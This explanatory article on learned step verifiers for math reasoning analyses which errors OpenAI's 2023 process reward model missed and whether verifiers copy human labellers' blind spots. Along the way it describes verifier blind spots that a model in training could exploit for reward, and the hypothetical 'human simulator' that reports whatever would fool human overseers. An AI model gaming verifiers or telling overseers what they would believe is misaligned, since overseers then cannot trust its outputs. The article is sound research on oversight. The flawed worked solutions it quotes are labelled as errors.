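# Which Reasoning Errors Learned Step Verifiers Miss, and Whether Human Graders Miss the Same Ones

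## What a step verifier does and how its misses are measured

A language model that solves a mathematics problem usually writes out its working step by step before giving an answer. A step verifier is a second model that checks whether each step is correct. Developers use step verifiers to pick the best of many attempted solutions and to reward a model during training. Researchers also see them as a route to scalable oversight, which means supervising AI work that people cannot fully check unaided. These uses depend on the verifier detecting mistakes, and even good verifiers miss some. The open questions are which mistakes they miss, why they miss them, and whether a human grader would have caught them.

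*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical example of a worked solution. The problem is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. In the solution, the numerator is x and the denominator is 3x − 7, so x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7), which expands to 5x = 6x − 14, so x = 14. Each line of the solution is a step. The OpenAI team had people label such steps as positive, negative or neutral, and for nearly all of the data the labellers stopped at the first negative step. The team trained its verifier on about 800,000 of these labels.

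The boundary between steps is a convention. Lightman and colleagues trained the model that wrote their solutions to put each step on a new line. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProcessBench*, a benchmark of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first error. Some solutions were divided into short fragments and others into long paragraphs, so the researchers used a language model to divide them all again into steps of more even size. The experts counted a step as wrong if it contained a bad calculation, an invalid deduction or a misapplied concept, or if it left out a condition or justification that the solution needed (an omission error).

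### Four kinds of grader

An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution. Developers train it on solutions whose final answers a program has checked, so it learns to predict whether the answer is right. (The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) uses the name more broadly, for any model that scores a complete response, including models of human preference.) Training on whether the final answer is right gives the model no information about where a wrong solution went wrong, and it teaches the model to approve bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Such reasoning is common on hard problems. Among solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues' experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and in 51.8% of those to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH.

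A process reward model (PRM) scores every step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues' PRM reads the solution once and, at the end of each step, outputs a probability that the step is correct. The training labels can come from people, as theirs did, or from an automatic procedure.

A critic model is a general language model prompted to find the mistake, usually without special training as a grader. Zheng and colleagues had their critics check a solution paragraph by paragraph and return the number of the first wrong paragraph, or −1 if there was none. Because a critic writes out its checking before giving a verdict, it can recompute a value or try a case. A PRM that scores in a single pass has much less room to do this. In one example, the model QwQ-32B-Preview checked the claim that cos θ = cos(180° − θ) by substituting θ = 30°, got two values of opposite sign, and rejected the step.

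An LLM judge is a language model that grades a whole answer or proof, with or without a marking scheme. This term, too, is used loosely. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses "LLM-as-a-judge" for any model that writes out feedback instead of giving only a score, which includes critics. It is better to distinguish the two by task, since a critic has to point to a step and a judge has to grade the whole.

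Recent systems combine features of these categories. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes one PRM that only labels the steps and another that writes a rationale before each label. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the grader writes out its reasoning, then labels every step and the final outcome, and only the outcome label counts towards its reward in training. It reasons like a critic and labels steps like a PRM, but learns from the same signal as an outcome reward model. So what a grader learned from and whether it reasons before answering are better guides to its likely mistakes than its name.

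### From step scores to a solution score

Ranking whole solutions with a PRM requires combining each solution's step scores into one number. The two common rules are to multiply the scores or take the lowest. Suppose solution A's three steps score 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90, and solution B's score 0.99, 0.99 and 0.75. Multiplying gives 0.729 for A and 0.735 for B, so B ranks slightly ahead. Taking the lowest gives 0.90 for A and 0.75 for B, so A ranks well ahead.

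Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores and treat the product as the probability that every step is correct. When their PRM chose among 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked a correct answer 78.2% of the time using the product and 77.6% using the minimum, so the choice of rule hardly mattered there. Multiplying slightly penalizes long solutions. Ten steps scored 0.97 each give a product of 0.74, while three give 0.91. Both rules are still in use. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for PRMs trained as yes-or-no classifiers and the minimum for PRMs that output real-valued scores.

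Neither rule can correct a bad step score. If the PRM gives 0.95 to all three steps of a solution C, including a wrong step, C scores 0.857 on the product and 0.95 on the minimum. C then ranks above both A and B on either rule, even if A and B have no errors.

Counting a verifier's mistakes requires a yes-or-no verdict on each step, so numerical scores need a cutoff. For PRMs with real-valued scores, Zheng and colleagues used the cutoff that gave the best result on their grade-school problems. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* tunes the cutoff on a harder set. Lightman and colleagues noticed that their large PRM leaned towards approval, so when they used it to label data for smaller PRMs, they treated a step as wrong if the large PRM gave more than a 20% chance of a negative label. A stricter cutoff lets fewer wrong steps through but rejects more correct ones, so a verifier's record on wrong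 steps means little without its record on correct ones.

### Counting misses

A miss is a wrong step or solution that the grader accepts as correct. A false alarm is a correct step or solution that the grader rejects. Lightman and colleagues show four misses, all wrong solutions that their PRM accepted. The technical literature mostly calls a miss a "false positive", since the positive verdict is "correct". This can confuse readers used to medical terms, where overlooking a disease is a false negative.

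Accuracy is a poor measure of a step verifier because most steps in most solutions are correct. If 10 steps in 100 are wrong, a verifier that accepts every step is 90% accurate but catches no errors. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested graders on solutions with deliberately inserted errors. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, a PRM, judged 82.0% of all steps correctly, and GPT-4o, prompted as a critic, judged 79.0% correctly. Yet the PRM caught 13.0% of the wrong steps and GPT-4o caught 58.2%. About 84% of the steps were correct, so accepting every step would have been more accurate than either grader.

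Recall on wrong steps looks straight at the problem. It is the share of wrong steps that the grader rejects, and the miss rate is whatever is left over. A grader can reach perfect recall by rejecting everything, so researchers pair recall with precision, the share of rejected steps that really are wrong. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This is a harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low. One can compute it for wrong steps, as here, or for correct steps, by counting acceptances in place of rejections. PRMScore, the headline measure in PRMBench, is a weighted mix of both:

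PRMScore = w₁ × F1 on wrong steps + w₂ × F1 on correct steps

Song and colleagues do not give the weights next to the formula, but their published figures are consistent with equal weights. *Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a later and similar benchmark, sets both weights to 0.5. The table compares the verifier that accepts everything with one that rejects 12 of the 100 steps, 6 of them correctly.

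| 100 steps, 10 of them wrong | Accepts everything | Rejects 12 steps, 6 rightly |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Recall on wrong steps | 0% | 60% |
| F1 on wrong steps | 0 | 54.5 |
| F1 on correct steps | 94.7 | 94.4 |
| PRMScore, equal weights | 47.4 | 74.5 |

PRMScore can distinguish these two, but accuracy cannot. A verifier that approves every step still gets a PRMScore of 47. Song and colleagues list random guessing at 50, but with their mix of steps and equal weights it would score closer to 43. A PRM that scores in the low fifties is therefore better than chance but not much better than approving everything. PRMBench also counts redundant and circular steps as errors, so some of the misses behind a low score are steps that a mathematician would consider clumsy but accept.

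ProcessBench instead requires the grader to name the earliest wrong step in a solution, or state that there is none. Zheng and colleagues chose this because it can be unclear whether the steps after an error are correct. If a step computes x = 2 when the value should be 3, the next line may follow valid algebra from that value, and it is hard to say whether that line is "wrong". Their "F1" is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which the grader correctly identifies the first error and the share of sound solutions that it passes. This is not the F1 defined above, so the two scores aren't comparable. The harmonic mean gives a low score to a grader that approves almost everything. On the grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct passed 100% of sound solutions and found the first error in 7.7% of flawed ones, for an F1 of 14.3, where a plain average would have been 54.

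Scores on first-error location can overstate how often a grader misses flawed solutions, because a grader that rejects a flawed solution but points to the wrong line gets no credit. That rejection is still enough for someone who only wants to filter out bad solutions.

Many papers skip step-level measures and report how often a PRM picks a solution with the right final answer, which is a different skill from judging individual steps. Song and colleagues had PRMs choose among eight solutions per problem and compared the results with PRMScore. The rank correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.05 for seven PRMs on two problem sets and 0.28 for thirteen PRMs on four. The correlations are low partly because best-of-eight selection barely separates PRMs, with the seven averaging between 72.7% and 75.1%. Still, a good record at picking answers is weak evidence of a low miss rate, and the survey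 *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says that a step-level score must accompany outcome accuracy.

### Random and systematic misses

Two verifiers with the same recall can fail in very different ways. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, sort errors into random and systematic, a distinction they take from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026). Both works concern reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems and an automatic checker rewards the attempts it accepts. A miss is random if the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong response, whatever the problem. It is systematic if the chance of acceptance depends on some property of the response, such as its format, a keyword or the kind of mistake in it. A blind spot, meaning a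 kind of error that a grader misses much more often than it misses other errors, is systematic in this sense.

A typical PRM gives the same text the same score every time, so none of its misses are random if the definition is taken literally. The practical question is whether the errors it accepts share a feature that a model writing solutions could find and repeat.

Suppose two verifiers each miss 30% of wrong solutions and reject 10% of correct ones. The first misses at random, while the second accepts every omission error, which make up 30% of the wrong solutions, and catches all the others. Pairing the first verifier with a checker that independently misses a random 30% of wrong solutions lets only 9% get past both, but if the second is paired with a checker that also accepts every omission error, 30% still get through.

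The difference between the two verifiers grows when a model trains on their verdicts. Gupta and Joshi define J as one minus the miss rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is how much more often a verifier rewards a correct solution than a wrong one. Both verifiers have J = 0.6 overall. If the misses are random, the training signal is weaker but still favors correct solutions. For omission errors alone, the second verifier has J = 1 − 1 − 0.1 = −0.1. It accepts every solution with the omission but only 90% of correct solutions, so a model in training earns slightly more reward by leaving things out.

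Egashira and colleagues tested the general point by deliberately adding errors to a checker while they trained two small language models to add and subtract decimals. Random wrong verdicts mostly delayed learning. When the checker accepted any answer within a band around the true one, learning stalled at a mediocre level. When it accepted only the half of that band on one side of the true answer, it accepted strictly fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse, especially for the larger model. They suggest that the lopsided reward pushed the models towards consistent over- or underestimates. The experiment used one simple task with errors put in by hand, and the checker looked at final answers, not steps, but it shows that the verifier with the lower miss rate is not always the safer one. Across their 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi also conclude that the structure of the errors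 matters more than their rate, though random errors also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. Their evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

A second reason to report the kind of error as well as the rate, which applies even if nobody trains on the verdicts, is that an overall miss rate depends on the mix of errors in the test. A verifier that catches 95% of calculation slips and 10% of omissions would catch 86.5% of the errors on a test where nine in ten are slips and the rest are omissions. On harder material with equal numbers of slips and omissions, the same verifier would catch 52.5%, so the first figure would greatly overstate its performance there.

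*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the observations available during this kind of training are not, in general, enough to detect or identify the errors the verifier accepts. Doing so requires extra information about which responses are actually correct.

ProcessBench gives that information for each solution but not by error type, because Zheng and colleagues judged it impractical to have their experts categorize the errors. PRMBench and Socratic-PRMBench start from correct solutions and have a language model insert an error of a chosen kind, so the type is known in advance. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a solution involving a differential equation fails at step 2 to substitute a known point to find the constant C, which stays undetermined from then on. The PRM accepted step 2 and rejected step 5, where the effect of the omission became apparent.

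## Four wrong solutions that OpenAI's 2023 verifier accepted

In an appendix, Lightman and colleagues print twelve solutions written by the same GPT-4 model (the generator). Their PRM accepted four correct solutions, caught an error in four others, and missed an error in the remaining four. Each solution comes with a short comment and the generator's pass rate, the share of its attempts at the problem that reached the right answer. The pass rates for the four misses range from 9.1% to 18.5%.

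### The four errors

In Problem 9, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball from his bag into Alice's. The question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. The generator correctly counted 5 × 6 = 30 possible outcomes, since Bob picks from six balls. It then counted five favorable outcomes, on the grounds that the two must exchange the same color and there are five colors, and gave the answer as 5/30, or 1/6.

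But once Alice has moved her ball, Bob's bag holds two balls of that color, and he can return either. That makes 5 × 2 = 10 favorable ways out of 30, so the answer is 1/3. The generator's solution counts the two matching balls separately in the total of 30 but as one ball in the 5 favorable ways. A worked solution to the original contest problem, *2006 AMC 10B Problem 17*, avoids this count by noting that whichever ball Alice moves, two of the six balls in Bob's bag will make the bags match. Trying the generator's method with a single color exposes the error. If each bag starts with one blue ball, the bags are certain to match at the end, but the method finds one favorable way out of two and gives a probability of 1/2.

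Problem 10 is about dog walkers. Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12. The ratio of their pay would be the same if Denali took on 4x more dogs or if x of Nate's dogs moved to Denali, and the task is to find x, which is not zero. The generator set this up correctly:

(16 + 4x)/12 = (16 + x)/(12 − x)

The generator correctly cross-multiplied, expanded and subtracted 192 from both sides to reach −16x + 48x − 4x² = 12x. Its next line, −4x² + 20x = 12x, is wrong. The x terms on the left add up to 32x, and getting 20x means subtracting 12x, which should have left 0 on the right. The generator then subtracted 12x from both sides, removing it from the left a second time. That gave −4x² + 8x = 0 and x = 2, when the correct equation is −4x² + 20x = 0 and x = 5.

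Substitution exposes the error. The two ratios should be equal, but x = 2 gives 24/12 = 2 and 18/10 = 1.8. With x = 5 they are 36/12 and 21/7, both 3. A reader can also test the wrong line before reaching the final answer. At x = 1, the step changes the left side from 28 to 16 but leaves the right side at 12.

Problem 11 asks how many digits repeat when 31/11111 is written as a decimal. The generator did the long division correctly. Starting from 31, it got the digits 0, 0, 2, 7 and 9, and the remainder was 31 again. It correctly used the repeated remainder to identify a repeating block, but it put the bar over 279 only and answered 3. The first remainder of 31 came before the two zeros, so the zeros belong to the block. The decimal is 0.00279 00279 ..., and five digits repeat.

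Dividing one digit further is enough to catch this error. If only 279 repeated, the next digit would be 2, but 11111 does not go into 310, so the next digit is 0. Multiplying top and bottom by 9 also shows the error. The fraction becomes 279/99999, and five nines in the denominator give a repeating block of five digits, 00279. The mistake is a natural one, since some decimals do have opening digits that never repeat, such as the question's own example of 0.4367 with only the last digit repeating.

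In Problem 12, a sequence starts 211, 375, 420, 523, and each later term follows the rule

xₙ = xₙ₋₁ − xₙ₋₂ + xₙ₋₃ − xₙ₋₄

The task is to find x₅₃₁ + x₇₅₃ + x₉₇₅. The generator correctly computed the first fourteen terms. The fifth is 267, the sixth to tenth are the first five with their signs flipped, and the eleventh to fourteenth are the first four again (211, 375, 420 and 523). The sequence therefore repeats every 10 terms, but the generator wrote that it repeats every 12. It divided 531, 753 and 975 by 12, got remainders of 3, 9 and 3, and calculated 420 − 523 + 420 = 317. Dividing by 10 instead gives remainders of 1, 3 and 5, so the correct answer is 211 + 420 + 267 = 898.

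A period of 12 would make x₁₃ equal to x₁, which is 211, but the generator's own list has x₁₃ = 420. *2001 AIME II Problem 3*, a solution page for the contest problem, gives a short proof of the right period as a hint. Substituting the rule for xₙ₋₁ into the formula for xₙ cancels everything except −xₙ₋₅, so each term is the negative of the term five places earlier, and the sequence repeats every ten terms. Lightman and colleagues thought it likely that some of their test problems appeared in the models' pretraining data. If this problem appeared there with its answer, the verifier still did not reject 317.

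In Problem 10, the generator subtracts 12x from the left side twice and leaves it on the right, where it should have been eliminated. In Problem 11, it drops two zeros. In Problem 12, it gives a period of 12 instead of 10. Counting from the first term to the eleventh and including both ends would explain an answer of 11, but no similar mistake explains 12.

### Errors the same verifier caught

The four errors that the PRM caught are not all easy to spot. In Problem 7, the generator needed the prime factors of 1092. It divided by 2 twice and by 3 once to reach 91, then divided by 3 again and got 31. This is wrong because 3 × 31 is 93 (91 is 7 × 13), and the PRM rejected the step. The solution's final answer was 36 instead of 25.

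Problem 6 asks for the mean score of a class in which 20 students scored 80, 8 scored 90 and 2 scored 100. The generator correctly wrote the total as 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2, then incorrectly simplified it to 80 × (20 + 1) + 90 × 8 + 100. The PRM also caught this error, which replaced one of the two 100s with an 80 and lowered the total from 2,520 to 2,500 and the mean from 84 to 83.33.

Problem 5 requires factoring x⁸ + 3x⁴ − 4. In one solution, the generator reached (x⁴ + 4)(x⁴ − 1) and then applied the difference of squares formula to both brackets. But x⁴ + 4 is a sum, and the generator's factors for it, (x² + 2)(x² − 2), multiply to x⁴ − 4. The PRM rejected this step. It also accepted a correct solution to the same problem, in which the generator used a less familiar identity to split x⁴ + 4 into (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2). The two results together are better evidence than either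 alone, because a verifier that approved any tidy factorization would have accepted both solutions, and one that tended to reject unusual algebra might have rejected the correct one.

A similar pair of solutions addresses a modular arithmetic problem, which asks for an odd number t between 0 and 23 such that t(t + 2) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. The PRM accepted a correct solution that reached t = 17 partly by trying values. Lightman and colleagues remark that trial and error is a common place for a model to claim that a guess works when it doesn't. In the wrong solution, Problem 8, the generator rewrote t(t − 21) as t(1 − 21), and the PRM caught the error. The PRM accepted the line before, which seems fair because its justification is odd but nothing in it is false. The solution ends with a supposed check that t = 1 satisfies the original equation, although 1 × 3 is 3. A verifier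 has to redo such checks, because a line reporting success is no evidence that the check succeeded.

### How far the misses share a feature

The verifier may have missed these errors because each wrong step is plausible, and refuting it takes a fresh count or a look back at earlier lines. If so, the verifier detects lines that are obviously wrong when read alone but misses errors that appear only when a line is compared with something else. The table lists the minimum a reader would need, apart from a little arithmetic, to refute each of the eight wrong steps.

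| Problem | Pass rate | Wrong step | Enough to refute it | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5% | Factors x⁴ + 4 as a difference of squares | The line itself | Caught |
| 8 | 5.8% | Rewrites t(t − 21) as t(1 − 21) | The line itself | Caught |
| 6 | 93.5% | Turns one of two 100s into an 80 | The line before | Caught |
| 7 | 48.0% | Divides 91 by 3 and gets 31 | The line before | Caught |
| 10 | 17.6% | Turns 32x into 20x on one side only | The line before | Missed |
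| 9 | 18.5% | Counts 5 favorable exchanges | A new count | Missed |
| 11 | 13.4% | Leaves two zeros out of the repeating block | The division over several earlier lines | Missed |
| 12 | 9.1% | Gives a period of 12 | The list of terms above | Missed |

The idea fits Problems 9, 11 and 12 well. In 11 and 12, every step before the error is correct, and the generator makes its mistake only when reading off the result. Each of the three statements also sounds reasonable by itself. Five colors suggest five exchanges, and a sequence like the one in Problem 12 could easily have had a period of 12.

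Problem 10 doesn't fit this pattern, because its error is ordinary algebra that anyone can refute by adding −16 and 48 from the line before. Stretching "a look back at earlier lines" to include the line immediately above doesn't help, because the PRM should then have missed Problems 6 and 7 as well. Problem 6 is the closest comparison, since in both cases the generator rearranges a sum and changes its value. Problem 6 is also far easier, which might explain why the PRM caught its error but missed the one in Problem 10. Difficulty can't explain the whole table, though, because the PRM caught errors in the two problems with the lowest pass rates.

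The wrong line in Problem 10 may be easy to accept because both of its sides are familiar and only their combination is wrong. Its left side, −4x² + 20x, is the left side of the correct equation, and its right side, 12x, is the right side of the previous line. This is a guess, and the appendix offers no way to test it.

The same three misses can be described more simply as mistakes in counting balls, digits and terms. None of the caught errors is a counting mistake. Lightman and colleagues lean toward this description in their comment on Problem 12, writing that this sort of counting mistake "occasionally fools the reward model". In these examples, the counting mistakes are also the ones that require looking back, so we can't tell which of the two caused the misses.

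*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), which studies other verifiers, divides wrong steps into math errors, such as bad arithmetic or a misapplied formula, and consistency errors, which conflict with the question, an earlier step or an established constraint. By these definitions, all four caught errors are math errors. Of the missed errors, Problem 12 is clearly a consistency error, Problem 11 is arguably one, Problem 9 could go either way, and Problem 10 is a math error. The division therefore roughly matches which errors the PRM caught and which it missed, with Problem 10 again the exception. The distinction may not matter much in practice, since the paper's PRM, which was trained to label the two kinds separately before scoring a step, had a PRMScore of 67.7, against 67.3 for a version that did not separate them.

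*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) includes an example that closely resembles Problem 12. A sequence starts at 1, and each term is twice the previous one plus 1. The first step of the solution correctly lists the next terms as 3, 7 and 15. The second proposes the formula aₙ = 2n − 1, which gives 5 for the third term, although the first step gives 7. A standard PRM gave the second step a score of 1.00. It also gave 1.00 to a later step that uses false algebra to justify the formula.

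Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to reading order. A standard PRM scores each step from the question and the text up to that point, so later text cannot change the score. This limit applies to one of the checks above. In Problem 10, a standard PRM could not substitute x = 2 while scoring the wrong line, because x = 2 appears only several lines later. It could still give the last step a low score, but Lightman and colleagues labelled steps only up to the first error, so their PRM had no training examples of steps after an error.

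Reading order does not explain the other misses, because the verifier had already read the evidence against each wrong step. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the term that refutes the formula is one line above it, and in Problems 11 and 12 everything needed to catch the error comes before it. As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues combine the usual score with a second one, for which the PRM reads the question and the later steps in reverse. This lowered the score of the bad formula to 0.31. On ProcessBench it raised the average F1 of a small PRM from 24.6 to 30.2, a clear gain but still a poor score. For Problem 12, the reverse reading would have left out the list of terms, because the list comes before the wrong step.

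Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested a broader version of the idea, that reward models respond more to a solution's coherence than to its correctness. They altered parts of the text in solved math problems and measured how much the scores changed. Deleting the question had little effect. When a small PRM picked the best of 16 solutions, the average accuracy over four problem sets was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it. Changing the numbers in the question affected the scores much more, especially on grade-school problems. They conclude that these models mainly assess coherence.

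The first result is weaker than it looks because a solution usually repeats what matters in the question. Someone who saw only the equation in Problem 10 could still check all the algebra that follows. The second result counts against the simplest form of the look-back idea. If changing a number in the question changes the score, the PRM responds to conflicts with earlier text, at least when the conflict is between printed numbers. Problem 12 has no such conflict. The number 10 never appears as a period, so a reader has to notice that the eleventh term equals the first and then subtract. The bad formula in Zhang and colleagues' example is similar, since the conflict appears only after substituting n = 3. A better version of the idea is that these verifiers miss conflicts that take a small calculation to find. Even this version does not explain why Lightman and colleagues' PRM caught Problem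 6 and missed Problem 10.

Results from these later models may also not apply to the 2023 one. Xu and colleagues' main experiments used a Skywork PRM with 1.5 billion parameters. In Pala and colleagues' comparison, a larger Skywork PRM scores only 36.2 on PRMBench, which is lower than the score for approving every step. Zhang and colleagues trained their PRMs on automatic labels, whereas Lightman and colleagues used human ones.

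The choice of examples is a bigger problem. Lightman and colleagues call their four correct solutions cherry-picked and do not explain how they chose the other eight. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the web page that announced the work, presents ten problems with commentary on the reward model's strengths and weaknesses, so the examples served as illustrations. All four misses also end in a wrong answer, which an answer key can expose. A wrong step in a solution that still reaches the right answer would be harder to find, and the appendix has no example of one. Eight errors chosen this way, all judged by one model, are too few to settle why it missed some and caught others, and an explanation devised after reading them will naturally seem to fit.

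The appendix also doesn't show how common each kind of miss was. Its only indication of frequency is the word "occasionally". The released training data doesn't provide these frequencies either, because its negative labels mark a step as wrong without identifying the error. Pala and colleagues had to use another language model to add that information. Measuring the miss rate for counting errors, or for conflicts with earlier lines, requires tests that record the type of each error.

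## The view that verifiers learn the blind spots of their human labellers

A verifier may miss certain errors because the people who labelled its training data missed them too. Training rewards a PRM for predicting the label a person gave each step, even when the label is wrong. If labellers usually pass a certain kind of wrong step, the PRM does better in training by passing it too.

Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM to maximize the log-likelihood of the labels, so the penalty for each step is −ln(p), where p is the probability the PRM gave to the labeller's choice. Suppose labellers accept a certain miscount 80% of the time. A PRM that gives these steps an 80% chance of being correct has an average penalty of 0.50. A PRM that detects the error and gives them a 5% chance has an average penalty of 2.41, so training pushes it towards the wrong verdict. Random mistakes do much less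 harm. If labellers get 10% of all steps wrong regardless of content, the best predictions are 90% for correct steps and 10% for wrong ones, and any cutoff between those values still separates the two.

### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, makes a more general version of this argument. It imagines an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the cameras will show after a series of actions. Some actions keep the diamond safe, while others swap it for a fake or tamper with the cameras, and the video looks the same in each case. To tell these cases apart, the developers train another part, the reporter, to answer questions about what is happening in the vault. The training answers come from people who watch the video.

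Two very different reporters could do well in this training. The "direct translator" puts what the predictor has computed about the vault into human terms. The "human simulator" infers what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. If people answer every training question correctly, the two score the same, and it is unclear which one training would produce. If people make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them. It would then report that the diamond is safe whenever the tampering is good enough to fool a person.

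A step verifier that works like a direct translator would report whether the step is wrong, as far as it can tell, while one that works like a human simulator would report whether a labeller would object. Learning that labellers rarely object to a short count with a plausible reason attached would be enough to give the second verifier a blind spot, even without a detailed model of human reasoning.

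Christiano and colleagues don't consider labelling mistakes the main obstacle. They write that the direct translator needs, in some sense, "zero systematic error" in the data, but they expect training to tolerate some errors if the learning method already favors honest answers. For example, if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 should be harmless. They also suggest penalizing an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong, and having an AI critic point out how the person might be mistaken.

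Human step labels are far less accurate than that. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the accuracy of PRM800K, the dataset Lightman and colleagues collected, at around 80%. The figure appears to refer to whole solutions, so the error rate per step would be lower, but still far above 1 in 10,000.

### How much a strong model copies

The human simulator argument shows that training rewards copying, but not how much copying happens in practice. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured this at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model (the student) on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

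PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

The students almost always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. But students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of several chatbot responses people preferred. This task is the closest to training a verifier, although its "correct" labels are human preferences.

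The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. A student often agreed with its supervisor on a larger share of examples than the supervisor got right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of examples and a student agrees with it on 80%, the student must share at least a third of the supervisor's errors. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying on language tasks by rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

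Larger student models copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This result counts against the view that verifiers inherit blind spots, but Burns and colleagues warn that it may not hold for human supervisors. Language models are trained on huge amounts of human writing, so human mistakes may be easier for them to predict than those of a small model.

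How much a student improves on its supervisor seems to depend heavily on how easily it can predict the supervisor's errors. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues used simple classifiers for both and gave the supervisor only some of the student's input features. The student could therefore reproduce every verdict, and it barely improved on its supervisor. When they instead flipped correct labels at random, keeping the same overall accuracy, the student did substantially better than its labels. In a set of language tasks, they also put all the wrong labels on the longest questions, and students learned this pattern much faster than they learned a weak model's errors.

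Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a related result for linear learners. In the main case they study, the student inherits whatever part of the supervisor's error it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, supervisors with an average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 in one situation and 6 in another, so equally accurate supervisors can produce a student that is more or less accurate than they are. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression. Real verifiers aren't linear, so these results explain how verifiers could inherit their labellers' errors, but not how much inheritance to expect.

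Later experiments had mixed results. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) repeats the set-up with 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the original tasks, and proposes complementary knowledge as an explanation for the gains, meaning that the student already has knowledge its supervisor lacks. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that the student often performed worse than its supervisors when the data changed between training and use. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), GPT-3.5-Turbo gained no mathematical reasoning ability from weak models' labels. The mathematical result is discouraging and the most relevant here, but the weak supervisors in all of these language experiments were models, so none of them shows how readily a verifier copies people.

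### How OpenAI collected its labels

PRM800K is the obvious place to look for inherited blind spots because people labelled all of it. Lightman and colleagues collected about 5% of the labels in a first phase. At each point in a solution, labellers compared several possible next steps and could write their own if all of them were bad. This was slow and repetitive. In the second phase, labellers worked through a complete solution and stopped at the first wrong step.

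The second phase had ten rounds. In each round, the generator produced many solutions to each problem and the current best PRM ranked them. Labellers then saw the highest-scoring solutions that ended in a wrong answer, and the team retrained the PRM before the next round. This was meant to focus labelling time on the PRM's mistakes, since it must have been wrong about at least one step in any such solution. Only 13.2% of the second-phase solutions reached the correct answer.

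Labellers could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution. Lightman and colleagues thought the answer would help labellers clear up their own misunderstandings, but a worked solution might bias them towards one method.

Before joining the second phase, each labeller had to judge 30 test solutions in which researchers had marked the steps that could reasonably count as wrong. The pass mark was 75% agreement, so a labeller could disagree with the researchers on seven of the 30 and still be admitted. The team used another 10 to 20 test problems in each round to find and remove labellers whose work had slipped. The inheritance view depends on whether different labellers failed on the same test solutions. Scattered failures would mostly have added noise to the PRM's training data, but if most labellers passed the same wrong steps, the PRM would have learned to pass them too.

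Comparing labellers with one another can't fully settle whether verifiers learn labellers' blind spots. Li and Cai show that disagreements between supervisors reveal how their errors differ, but not the error they share. Discarding disputed labels has the same limit. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ProcessBench team dropped 30% of its annotated solutions because agreement was low. This removes solutions that divided the experts but keeps any error that they all missed.

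OpenAI's written instructions may also have led labellers to make some systematic mistakes. OpenAI told them that a good step should take no more than about 30 seconds to verify, and that a step needing pencil and paper was bad. Labellers who followed this rule would reject an obscure calculation, but they might accept a wrong count with a simple explanation because it can seem quick enough to verify.

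Another instruction affects which step is marked wrong when a solution omits a case. In one example, a solution to x² + x = 0 divides by x on the condition that x is not 0, then gives x = −1 as the only answer. Labellers may mark the division as good and reject only the final answer, which is reasonable because the division step states its condition and the x = 0 case is never covered. But a verifier that learned this convention would flag the missing case only at the end, and would be scored as missing the error on a benchmark that places it at the division.

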